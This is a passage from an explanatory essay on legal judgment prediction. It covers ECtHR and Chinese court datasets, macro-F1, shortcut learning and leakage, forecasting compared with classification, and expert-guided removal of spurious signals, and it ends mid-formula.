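# Spurious shortcuts in legal judgment prediction and what trustworthy systems would require

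## How a judgment prediction model can be right for the wrong reason

In legal judgment prediction (LJP), a computer program takes a text about a court case and outputs an outcome for the case. The outcome may be a violation of a human right, a criminal charge, an applicable law article, a prison sentence, or a win or loss. Scholars tried this with statistics long before machine learning. Fred Kort published a mathematical analysis of US Supreme Court decisions on the right to counsel in 1957. Most researchers now treat LJP as text classification, in which a program learns from thousands of past cases and their recorded outcomes. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) suggested in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* that lawyers could use such a program to estimate a client's chances, and that human rights organisations could use it to look for bias in a court's decisions.

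Many judgment prediction models score well, but a model can do so by relying on a document's paragraph numbering or on a phrase that the court uses only after it has decided the case. Such a model is right about the cases at hand for a reason no lawyer would accept, and it stops being right when the numbering or the phrase changes.

### What goes in and what comes out

The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg rules on complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Chalkidis and colleagues collected about 11,500 of its cases. In the simplest version of their task, a program reads the list of facts in a case, about 2,500 words on average, and predicts whether the court found any violation. In a harder version, it predicts which of 66 provisions, if any, the court found violated. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights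 Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds a version in which the program also receives the articles that the applicant invoked, since the judges know those too.

In the Chinese version of the task, a model takes the facts of a criminal case and predicts the law article, the charge and the prison term. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, released 2,676,075 such cases from the public database of the Supreme People's Court, covering 183 articles and 202 charges. One entry links the facts about a defendant named Hu to Article 234 of the criminal law, the charge of intentional injury and a term of 12 months. The collection is simpler than a real docket because Xiao and colleagues dropped every case with more than one defendant, and every charge or article that occurred fewer than 30 times.

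A decision of the UK Employment Tribunal may settle several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts the result of each claim separately. The program receives a few words describing the claim ("discrimination due to age") and a short summary of the facts, and outputs win, loss or other. "Other" covers results such as an order to submit more evidence.

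In all of these forms, the program predicts the outcome directly from the facts. It does not have to identify a rule, apply it or weigh competing interests, which is most of what a court does.

### The parts of a judgment and who writes them

The input nearly always comes from the judgment itself, so it matters how courts write judgments. The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) require a judgment to include, among other things, an account of the procedure, the facts, a summary of the parties' submissions, the reasons in law, and the "operative provisions", which state the result. According to Santosh and colleagues, court staff draft the facts section over the course of the proceedings and do not finalise it until the decision is settled. The section does not state the outcome, but whoever finishes it may know which facts the reasoning needs, and is likely to give those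 facts more room than the ones that turned out not to matter.

Chinese criminal judgments share a layout, with separate parts for the parties, the facts, the court's view and the result. Xiao and colleagues used the facts as input and extracted the labels automatically from the result. For the UK cases, Watson and colleagues used summaries that a language model had written from the tribunal's published decisions. The model was instructed to leave out statements of the outcome, but the decisions were written after the outcome was reached, and a summary can still contain traces of it.

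The term "prediction" is used for two different tasks. *Outcome classification* labels a case from text written after, or alongside, the decision. *Outcome forecasting* predicts a decision only from material that existed before it. Most published work is classification, largely because claim forms and case files are seldom public. Forecasting has proved harder where researchers could try it.

### The models

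The oldest kind of model still in use is the word-count classifier. It counts the words and short phrases in a text, usually giving more weight to terms that are frequent in that text and rare elsewhere (TF-IDF). Training assigns each term a number for or against each outcome, and the model adds up the numbers. It doesn't represent what a sentence means, but anyone can inspect the numbers, which makes it useful for finding out which terms predict the outcomes in a dataset.

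A fine-tuned transformer starts from a neural network such as BERT, which its developers trained on large amounts of general text to represent each word using the words around it. Researchers then add an output layer and continue training on labelled cases. Legal-BERT is a variant first trained on legislation, court cases and contracts. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, far fewer than the facts of a typical Strasbourg case take up. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore encoded each fact separately and combined the results, a design they called HIER-BERT.

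A user can prompt a large language model to predict a judgment without training it on labelled cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the model the facts of a Strasbourg case and tells it to decide whether there was a violation of Article 10, on freedom of expression. The model must set out its assessment in titled steps and cite the numbered paragraphs of the facts. Watson and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek for only a label, in one condition with no examples and in another with five solved examples.

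### Macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the others. The usual remedy in this field is macro-F1. For each class, *precision* is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and *recall* is the share of cases in that class that the model correctly identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

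In an invented set of 100 cases, 66 have a violation and 34 do not. A model correctly predicts 60 of the violations and misses 6. It gets 20 of the other 34 cases right and wrongly predicts a violation in 14.

| Class | True cases | Predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 66 | 74 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| No violation | 34 | 26 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

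Accuracy is 80%, but macro-F1 is (0.86 + 0.67) ÷ 2, or about 0.76, because the model is weak on the smaller class. A model that always answers "violation" would have 66% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.40, because its F1 would be 0.80 for violations and zero for non-violations. Chalkidis and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 39.7 on a scale of 100 for this strategy on their test set. Their word-count classifier scored 71.8 and HIER-BERT 82.0. Plain BERT, with its input cut off at 512 word pieces, scored 17.0, well below a coin toss.

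The gap can be much wider in the Chinese data, where the ten most common charges make up 79% of cases and the ten rarest 0.12%. The best neural network that Xiao and colleagues tried predicted the right charge 97.6% of the time, but its average recall was only 21.4% when every charge was weighted equally.

Macro-F1 corrects only for class imbalance, so a model that predicts both rare and common outcomes correctly for the wrong reasons still has a high macro-F1.

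### Shortcuts and their relatives

The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who brought many older findings under one name. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

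A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and the outcome that does not reflect a legal reason and may vanish in new data. Santosh and colleagues give the example of the respondent state. Applicants allege certain violations more often against a small number of governments, so a country's name correlates with the outcome, although no judge should find a violation because of which country is accused.

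That correlation exists in the world. Others come from how the data was assembled, a distinction that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws for machine learning in general. In the Strasbourg collection of Chalkidis and colleagues, for example, about 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases are complaints that the court declared inadmissible, meaning that it never examined their substance, and the dataset labels them all "no violation". In admissible cases, a section on procedure comes before the facts and uses up the first paragraph numbers. In inadmissible cases it does not, so the facts start at a lower number. A low starting number therefore predicts "no violation". Such a feature, which predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a legal reason for the outcome, is called a *shortcut*.

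A *confounder* influences both the text and the outcome, so that the two correlate without one explaining the other. Admissibility is one here. The court can dismiss a complaint that missed the time limit without setting out many facts, so inadmissibility makes the text short and also fixes the label. Short texts then go with "no violation", though brevity has no legal effect. (Many machine learning papers say "confounder" when they mean the shortcut feature itself, in this case the length.)

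*Leakage* is information about the outcome that appears in the input but would not be available when making a real prediction. Watson and colleagues give the phrase "respondents failed to" as an example. After hearing the evidence, a tribunal may write that an employer failed to show something, but an employee deciding whether to sue does not have that finding.

Finally, a *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Chalkidis and colleagues trained on cases up to 2013, half of them with violations, and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018, 66% of them with violations. Shifts do not create shortcuts, but people usually discover shortcuts through them. The terms overlap; for example, a leaked phrase is also a shortcut.

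### Why training does not favour the law

To train a classifier is to adjust its parameters until its average error on the training cases is as small as possible. In symbols, training minimises

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the text of case i, yᵢ its recorded outcome, f(xᵢ) the model's prediction and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The judges' reasons appear nowhere in this expression. If the length of a detention and a quirk of the court's template predict the outcome equally well, either one lowers the average by the same amount. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the result as machines "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

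In practice, the spurious feature often has an advantage over the relevant one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend towards whatever is easier to learn, and that they favour the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Legally relevant features tend to be noisy because the facts in a judgment are a selection, a standard such as "degrading treatment" calls for weighing, and judges disagree with one another. A spurious feature such as a paragraph number has none of these problems. More data of the same kind does not reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities.

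The usual test does not show whether a model is right for the wrong reason. Researchers commonly shuffle their cases and set some aside, as Xiao and colleagues did with 965,219 of theirs. The held-out cases are new to the model, but they come from the same courts and use the same templates, so an accidental feature predicts the outcome there as well as it did in training. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which a network tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position in the frame each distinguish the two, so a rule based on any of them passes a test on similar pictures. Only pictures that break the pattern show that the network had learned position. Splitting cases by date, as in the Strasbourg data, is a stricter test, but an accidental feature of the template still predicts the outcome for as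 long as the court keeps that template.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, 500 with a violation and 500 without. The legally relevant facts, read correctly, point to the right answer in 750 cases, while an accidental formatting difference points to it in 900. A model that relies on the formatting therefore scores 90% and ranks above a model that relies on the law, which scores 75%. If each model makes as many errors on violations as on non-violations, their macro-F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.75, so switching to this better metric does not change the ranking.

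If the two signals' errors are independent, combining them would not make the model more accurate. Both signals would be right in 675 cases and both wrong in 25, while only the accident would be right in 225 and only the law in 75. When the signals disagree, the accident is three times as likely to be correct, so the rule with the fewest errors always follows the accident. It gets 675 + 225 = 900 cases right, the same as if it ignored the law. A model that outputs probabilities would gain a little from the law, because it could be about 96% confident when the signals agree and only 75% when they conflict, but it would still give the same answers.

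Suppose the court then changes its template and the accidental pattern disappears. The model that relied on the pattern, which had scored higher on the benchmark, gets 500 of the next 1,000 balanced cases right, no better than chance. The model that relied on the law still gets 750. If the pattern instead reverses and points to the wrong outcome nine times in ten, the first model's accuracy falls to 10%.

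Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly these numbers, using images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each image so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on a test set where the link between colour and label was reversed. The same kind of network, trained on grey images, scored 73.0% on that test.

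The same thing happens with text. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had models name the emotion in short texts, and they inserted the word "honestly" more often when the emotion was more excited. BERT's accuracy was 91.4% while this pattern held and 20.3% when they reversed it. Linking the label to a formal or casual style had a similar effect, with accuracy falling from 89.1% to 30.2%. The style result is closer to the legal problem, since a court's stylistic habits are harder to spot and delete than a single word. Llama models of the time, though larger, were not reliably more robust. However, these shortcuts were planted at full strength, so the drops in accuracy are weak evidence of how strong the accidental shortcuts in a legal dataset are.

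### The two halves of robustness

A robust legal prediction system should give the same prediction when irrelevant details change and a different one when relevant facts or the law change in ways that affect the outcome. An *invariance test* checks whether the prediction stays the same after an irrelevant edit, such as renumbering the paragraphs or changing the applicant's surname. A *directional test* changes something relevant and checks whether the prediction moves in the expected direction. For example, moving the date of the complaint past the time limit should make a predicted finding of violation less likely.

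Neither invariance tests nor directional tests are much use alone. A program that answers "violation" to everything passes every invariance test. Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of failure excessive invariance. A network can be insensitive to nearly all the features a person would use. A model that reacts to every change of wording may pass many directional tests, but it is just as useless to a lawyer.

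Chalkidis and colleagues made an early check on whether models rely on the names of people and places by replacing them with generic tags. HIER-BERT's macro-F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and the scores of the other neural models that could process the full facts changed by less than a point. But they retrained the models on the masked text, so the result shows how well a model can do without the names, not how much the original models relied on them.

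Deciding which changes belong to which half takes legal knowledge. Nationality should make no difference to whether the police beat a detainee, but it can matter a great deal to whether a state may deport him. Statistics alone cannot settle the question. Arjovsky and colleagues treat a correlation as spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That definition works for an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them. In law, however, a legally relevant correlation can end when a legislature amends the statute, while a spurious one that reflects a clerk's drafting habit may last for decades.

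## The European Court of Human Rights: predicting from judgments and from earlier documents

Unlike most courts, the European Court of Human Rights puts summaries of some pending cases online, often years before the judgment. A researcher can therefore have a model predict the outcome of the same case twice, once from the early summary and once from the facts in the final judgment. Models have usually done much worse with the early summary.

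### An application's path through the court

A person who believes that a state has violated the Convention posts an application to the court. The court registers it and sends it to a legal division that knows the law of the country concerned. The application then goes to a single judge, a committee of three judges or a chamber of seven. A Grand Chamber of seventeen takes a few cases, usually about how to interpret the Convention. Most applications fail early. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2020 the court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible, while its chambers decided 762 cases covering 1,901 applications.

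If an application passes the first examination, the court may notify the government, a step known as *communication*. The European Court of Human Rights' *Information to applicants* (2019) explains that the government may then submit written observations on the admissibility and merits of the complaint. The court prepares a document for this step, the "communicated case", which summarises the facts as the applicant described them and lists questions for the government. In a Hungarian case communicated in June 2014, one question was whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment under Article 3. Only about 15 to 20% of applications get this far, and the court skips the step for repetitive complaints.

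Once it has heard from the government, the court may still declare the application inadmissible. Otherwise it gives judgment.

| Stage | Document | Who writes it | In the court's online database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Application form | Applicant or lawyer | No |
| Communication | Summary of facts, questions to the government | The court, from the applicant's account | Yes, from 2000 onwards |
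| Reply | Written observations | The government | No |
| Decision | Judgment or inadmissibility decision | The court | Judgments, and some inadmissibility decisions |

### The 2016 study and its critics

In the best-known early study, *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) used only the judgments. They collected 584 cases on torture and degrading treatment (Article 3), fair trial (Article 6) and private and family life (Article 8). The court had found a violation in half of the cases under each article. For each section of a judgment, they counted the 2,000 most frequent words and phrases of up to four words, and they also grouped related phrases into 30 topics. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two outcomes. They did this ten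 times, each time training on nine tenths of the cases and testing on the rest.

Their best model was right 79% of the time on average. It combined the topics with the "circumstances of the case", the part of the facts section covering the applicant's story. The circumstances alone gave 76%, and the law section, which contains the legal arguments, only 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. The support is thin, because 360 of the 584 cases had no law section in their data. They attributed this to inadmissible applications, which count as non-violations, but only 292 of the cases were non-violations, so inadmissibility cannot explain all the missing sections.

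Medvedeva and colleagues later reported a more basic problem: the input still contained arguments by the court that referred to the outcome, which made the scores too high. An earlier study from the same Groningen group had corrected this and reached 75% on average over nine articles. Partly because of such cases, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols divided outcome classification into two tasks in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022). In outcome identification, a program finds a verdict stated in the text, while in outcome-based categorisation it labels a judgment after the researcher has removed the verdict. Aletras and colleagues intended to do categorisation, but some of their models were partly doing identification. The 76% from the circumstances section alone should be less affected, since that section comes before the court's reasoning.

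The legal scholars Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, objected to the word "predicting" even for a clean facts section, because the court releases that section together with the decision. They compared this to predicting whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a report of what was on the judge's plate at the time. They also pointed out that Aletras and colleagues had kept only English-language cases (about a third of the court's decisions) under three articles, then discarded more cases at random to balance the outcomes.

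Aletras and colleagues anticipated the first objection. They wrote that the court might tailor its account of the facts to a preferred outcome, and they called the judgment a "crude" proxy for the applications and briefs they could not obtain. But they gave reasons to think the distortion was limited. The court mostly takes the facts from the national courts that heard the case first, it has to present them neutrally, and by that stage the parties usually dispute what the facts mean in law rather than the facts themselves. Pasquale and Cashwell replied that a judge who knows the result will still include helpful facts and drop awkward ones, and that nobody had shown how closely the published facts match the earlier record, though they had no measurements either.

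### The same cases, before and after judgment

In a 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues downloaded the court's English-language communicated cases, judgments and admissibility decisions and matched them by application number. For forecasting, they used the communicated case as input, including the court's questions to the government. For classification, they used the facts section of the final document, which the court had compiled after hearing both sides. Both tasks used the same set of cases.

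Medvedeva and colleagues labelled a case a violation if the court found a breach of at least one article. They counted applications that the court had rejected on their merits as non-violations, because they regarded these as clearer examples of non-violation. When the court split a communicated case into several judgments, they labelled the case a violation if any of those judgments found one, and took the final facts from a randomly chosen judgment with the matching label. When the court merged several communicated cases into one judgment, they kept one of those cases at random.

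For each year from 2016 to 2020, they tested on that year's decisions and trained only on older cases. They balanced the training sets by dropping the oldest violation cases but did not balance the test sets. The training sets grew from 640 cases for the 2016 test to 2,264 for the 2020 test, still less than a third of what Chalkidis and colleagues had.

The three models were an SVM, H-BERT and Legal-BERT. The SVM used counts of phrases of up to five words. H-BERT followed the hierarchical design of Chalkidis and colleagues but read only the first eight facts, up to 1,024 word pieces in all. Legal-BERT, used alone, read 512 word pieces. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

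| Model and input | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, final facts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SVM, communicated case | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| H-BERT, final facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| H-BERT, communicated case | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Legal-BERT, final facts | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Legal-BERT, communicated case | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

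A later survey, *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023), reports that the best model in this experiment scored 0.92 on final judgments and only 0.64 on facts available beforehand. Those are H-BERT's scores for 2019, the year its gap was widest. The SVM was slightly better than H-BERT at forecasting that year. Averaged over 2016 to 2019, H-BERT scored 0.85 from the final facts and 0.66 from the communicated cases, and the SVM scored 0.78 and 0.65. A gap of 13 to 24 points, depending on the model, is a fairer summary of those four years than 28.

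In 2020 the gap disappeared, and for H-BERT it reversed. Forecasting scores hardly changed, but classification scores fell sharply because the models labelled far too many cases "no violation". H-BERT found only 38% of the violations, down from 93% the year before. Medvedeva and colleagues checked for changes in the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the format of the documents, found nothing that would explain the drop, and treated the year as an anomaly. A drop confined to the judgment text would be expected if a shortcut in that text had stopped working, but they found no such shortcut, and a single odd year could have other causes.

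The forecasting scores contain a little signal. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 58% of the 2019 test cases, while the three models were right in 61 to 67% using the communicated cases. In 2020 the same constant answer would have been right in 67% of cases, and the models were right in 60 to 65%. Accuracy slightly disadvantages models trained on balanced data, however, and on macro-F1 the constant answer would have scored about 0.40 in 2020, well below all three. The neural networks clearly outperformed the SVM only with the final facts, and only until 2019. With the communicated cases, H-BERT never led the SVM by more than two points, and Legal-BERT always scored below it.

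### A public forecasting site

The same group also published its forecasts online. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that retrains its model every month on past cases, predicts the newest decisions from their communicated cases, and shows each prediction next to the court's decision. It also highlights the sentences most strongly associated with a violation or a non-violation. Its database held 4,929 communicated cases. For training, the group added the facts sections of judgments in cases that the court had never communicated. This is legitimate for a forecasting system as long as the text used for each prediction predates the decision.

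They reported 75% accuracy, better than the SVM's 65 to 68% for 2018 to 2020 in the 2021 comparison. The additional training data may be one reason, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because accuracy also depends on how many violations the court finds in a given month. COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, a review from a research project on computational law in Brussels, noted in 2021 that the monthly accuracy fluctuated a great deal. It also noted that the site published its predictions only after the judgment, although the method allowed earlier publication. Applicants with pending cases therefore could not look up a forecast.

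Even a forecast published before the judgment would come too late for some of the proposed uses. Aletras and colleagues had suggested that a prediction system could help the court decide which applications to examine first. But the court produces the communicated case only after sifting the applications, so a system for that purpose would have to read the application forms, which are often in the applicant's own language. According to Medvedeva and McBride, a more realistic user is an applicant whose case the court has just communicated and who is wondering whether to settle.

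### How rare forecasting is

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used data that would have been available before the decision, and seven of those used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data was private and could not be checked. The 12 covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%, while some of the other papers reported 98 or 99%.

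*JURI SAYS* was the only one of the text-based systems to exceed 70% accuracy. Systems that read plaintiffs' claims or complaints in US civil cases reached 67% and 61%. A model that read lower-court decisions in German tax cases to forecast the appeals had an F1 of 57%. The systems above 70% mostly relied on information other than the text of the case. For the US Supreme Court, researchers can use a database in which experts have coded 240 variables per case, and adding features of the oral argument brought accuracy to 74%. A study of asylum decisions reached 79% using data that included seemingly unrelated features such as the weather and news trends. Researchers in this field worry about predictions made without legal reasons, and features like these can be shortcuts even when they are available before the decision.

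The papers behind the 56 to 79% range study different courts, where the most common outcome varies in frequency, and use documents from different stages of a case, so the range does not measure how predictable courts are. It does show that the very high scores elsewhere come from an easier task. For this reason, Medvedeva and McBride reject popular benchmarks made of facts from judgments, including the Chinese collection of Xiao and colleagues, as tests of forecasting. Their paper ends with a checklist for future systems.

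### Why a lawyer has different facts

Before a judgment, a lawyer has a client's account, some documents and perhaps the other side's reply. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over a shop lease in which the landlord claimed 142,082 yuan and said that the tenant had still not moved out by 7 July 2023. The tenant produced an application to close the store and a chat record to show that he had left on 31 May. The judge found that he had not moved out before July and therefore owed rent for June, and awarded 35,752 yuan. The facts section of the judgment records that finding. Before the judgment, either party's lawyer could have listed all the evidence and still not known which date the court would accept.

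The facts presented also change during the proceedings, as each side adjusts its account to answer the other's and witnesses say things at the hearing that they had not said before. The judge then selects from this material. Medvedeva and McBride quote an earlier study's description of the facts in judgments as "highly selective summaries of the original case record". A lawyer who doesn't yet know which rule will decide the case cannot make the same selection.

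How far this applies is less clear in Strasbourg than in a trial court. If Aletras and colleagues are right that the parties there seldom dispute the facts, few cases will depend on a finding like the one about the tenant's departure. The outcome would then affect the text mainly through the selection and wording of the facts.

### Leakage or missing facts?

The communicated case contains only the applicant's account, while the final facts include the government's reply and what the court learned from its investigation. A model given the final facts may do better because the wording reveals the result, or because it has more of the information the judges legitimately relied on, so the gap between classification and forecasting does not directly measure leakage.

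Medvedeva and colleagues tested one simple version of the second explanation. The final facts were slightly longer, averaging about 2,000 words against 1,800, so they cut text from the middle until the lengths matched. The SVM's scores barely fell, from 0.78, 0.79 and 0.62 for 2018, 2019 and 2020 to 0.77, 0.83 and 0.61. They concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts, but the test only rules out length as the explanation. A text of 1,800 words that covers both sides still contains information that a one-sided text of the same length lacks.

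Their other observations are just as ambiguous. The SVM's 100 most important phrases averaged about 2.5 words with the final facts and about 1.4 with the communicated cases. The longer phrases could reflect either stock wording that goes with an outcome or more specific facts. With the communicated cases, all the models were better at recognising violations than non-violations, as one would expect if the text lacked the government's answer.

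There is also independent evidence that missing information matters. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an experiment by Karl Branting and others on misconduct complaints against US lawyers, in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate or close the case. The best weighted F1 was 0.52 with only the text of the complaint, and 0.70 when the models also received codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations. The codes came from later in the process but did not record the decision, so the improvement here seems to come from more relevant information.

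Separating the two effects would require a third text for each case. Someone who does not know the outcome would read the whole file as it stood before the decision, including the government's observations, and write a facts section in the court's usual form. The same model would then predict the outcome from the communicated summary, from this blind version and from the court's final facts. The first two texts differ mainly in how much information they contain, and the last two mainly in whether the writer knew the outcome.

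Suppose the model scores 0.66 from the communicated cases and 0.85 from the final facts. If it scores 0.80 from the blind versions, missing information accounts for 14 of the 19 points and hindsight for five. If it scores 0.69, missing information accounts for three and hindsight for 16. All three texts would need the same layout so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as the paragraph numbering. The safest way to keep the writers blind is to use pending cases. This fits a proposal by Medvedeva and McBride to collect data on undecided cases, make the predictions and wait for the court to rule. Access would be an obstacle because the applications and the government's observations aren't in the public database. The court's own drafts of the facts would be even better material, if it keeps dated versions.

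### Predicting the findings of fact

Liu and colleagues tried to supply the missing facts through *legal fact prediction*, in which a language model reads the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence and predicts the facts the judge will find. It then predicts the judgment from the claims, the evidence and these predicted facts. The researchers compared this method with predicting the judgment directly from the evidence and with predicting it from the facts the court found.

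Their dataset has 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, such as unpaid wages, inheritance and house leases. Three legal experts removed cases whose judgments described the evidence too vaguely. For each claim, the model predicted whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected it. The language models received instructions but no training on these cases. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the four general-purpose models.

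| Model | From evidence | With predicted facts | From the court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.2 | 50.5 |

Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts first closes 38.5% of the gap between scores from the evidence and scores from the facts found by the court. The gap is only 3.7 points, so the gain is 1.4 points. All the scores are low, given that always answering "fully supported" would be right for 38.7% of the claims. Two models specialised in law scored below that with every kind of input. These models are from 2024 and newer ones would probably score higher, but the comparison between inputs is still informative.

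The method helped least when the defendant had submitted evidence as well as the plaintiff, which is where it should matter most because there is a real conflict to resolve. In those cases, predicted facts raised the average only from 43.6 to 44.1%, and GPT-4o became slightly less accurate. When only the plaintiff had submitted evidence, the average rose from 51.6 to 54.4%.

The order of the evidence, which has no legal significance, also affected the models' predictions. When the defendant's evidence came first and the plaintiff's last, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted in 1.8% of cases that the plaintiff would lose every claim. Reversing the order raised this share to 18.4%, close to the true figure of 17.2%, and raised the model's accuracy from 39.8% to 49.6%. Giving the model the court's own findings changed its accuracy by less than this.

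The two experiments differ too much for the small gap in these cases to show that missing facts explain little of the large gap in Strasbourg. The Strasbourg models were trained on thousands of labelled judgments and could learn the court's drafting habits, which a language model working from instructions alone has much less opportunity to do. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o extract the evidence in the Chinese dataset from the published judgments, where the court had already summarised it, rather than from case files. Even the predictions "from evidence" therefore used text written after the decision.

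## Removing distracting signals from Strasbourg cases with an expert's help

Researchers who cannot obtain case files from before a decision can instead search the published facts for signals that no judge would accept as a reason, and train a model not to use them. Santosh and three colleagues did this for the Strasbourg court in 2022. One of them, Oana Ichim of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, is an expert on the court. She decided which signals were irrelevant, marked the paragraphs that mattered and rated the results.

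### Two kinds of document under one label

Chalkidis and colleagues had put complaints that the court refused to examine in the same class as complaints that it examined and rejected. Santosh and colleagues measured how the two classes differ in the training data.

| | Violation | "No violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
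| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Texts containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |

The last row comes from a stock sentence. Almost every inadmissibility decision opens its facts with the applicant's name and nationality and says which lawyer represented them before the court. In admissible cases, these details appear in the procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore mostly shows what kind of document the text came from. A rule that predicts "no violation" when the word appears and "violation" otherwise would be right in about three quarters of the training cases.

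A later recount makes the problem look worse. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked the same labels and found only 652 true non-violations among the 3,549. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the court had found a violation but the recorded conclusion lacked the keyword used for labelling. In the test set, 382 of the 1,024 "no violation" labels were correct. A model's score on that class therefore depends mainly on how well it recognises inadmissible complaints. This could be useful if the model detects legal reasons for a complaint to fail, such as a missed deadline, but recognising the layout of an inadmissibility decision doesn't help someone whose complaint is still pending.

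### How far the baseline relied on the layout

The baseline model divides a case into packets of up to 512 word pieces and encodes each with Legal-BERT. It then combines the packets using attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each word and each packet. Its macro-F1 on the test set was 81.23. When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases without changing the model, the score fell to 51.16, close to the score of about 49 that tossing a coin would give.

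The drop shows that the model relies heavily on the paragraph numbers, though it may slightly exaggerate how much. Some inadmissible cases are too short to have paragraph numbers, so the model could have learned that a text without them is probably a "no violation". Deleting the numbers would then remove one clue and add a false one to every case where the court had found a violation.

They then retrained the network on texts without numbers, and it scored 82.67, slightly more than the original. So the network didn't need the paragraph numbers for a high score, even though the first model had depended on them. But the retrained model could still use the stock sentence and the length of the text. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, trained models changed their prediction to "no violation", but the researchers don't say in how many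 cases this worked. They also found that small decision trees, which only check whether certain single words occur, scored almost as well as the neural networks.

### Four versions of the task

Santosh and colleagues used the dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues only to predict whether the court had found any violation. For the rest of their experiments, they used LexGLUE, a newer collection of about 11,000 admissible Strasbourg cases covering ten provisions of the Convention. In one task, the model reads the facts and predicts which provisions the applicant invoked. In another, it predicts which ones the court found violated.

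Predicting which provisions were violated partly depends on recognising the topic. Applicants invoked Article 6, on fair trial, in 60% of the training cases, and the court found a violation in 85% of those. A model can therefore do well by predicting Article 6 whenever a case concerns court proceedings. The version of the task that also gives the model the invoked provisions removes this shortcut, because the model then only has to predict which complaints succeeded. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) later reused this version.

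### Finding the suspicious words

Santosh and colleagues began their search for distracting words with decision trees, which sort cases by applying a series of tests, here whether a given word occurs in the text. They limited the trees to a depth of three, so each case passes through at most three tests, and the words in the tree are those that separate the outcomes best. They noted these words, deleted them from the data and trained a new tree, which had to rely on other words. After several rounds they had a list of strong predictors. One large tree would have been less suitable, because the most informative words sit near its root and the lower branches pick up rarer ones.

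To keep very rare words off the list, they used a measure called local mutual information. For a word t and an outcome y it is

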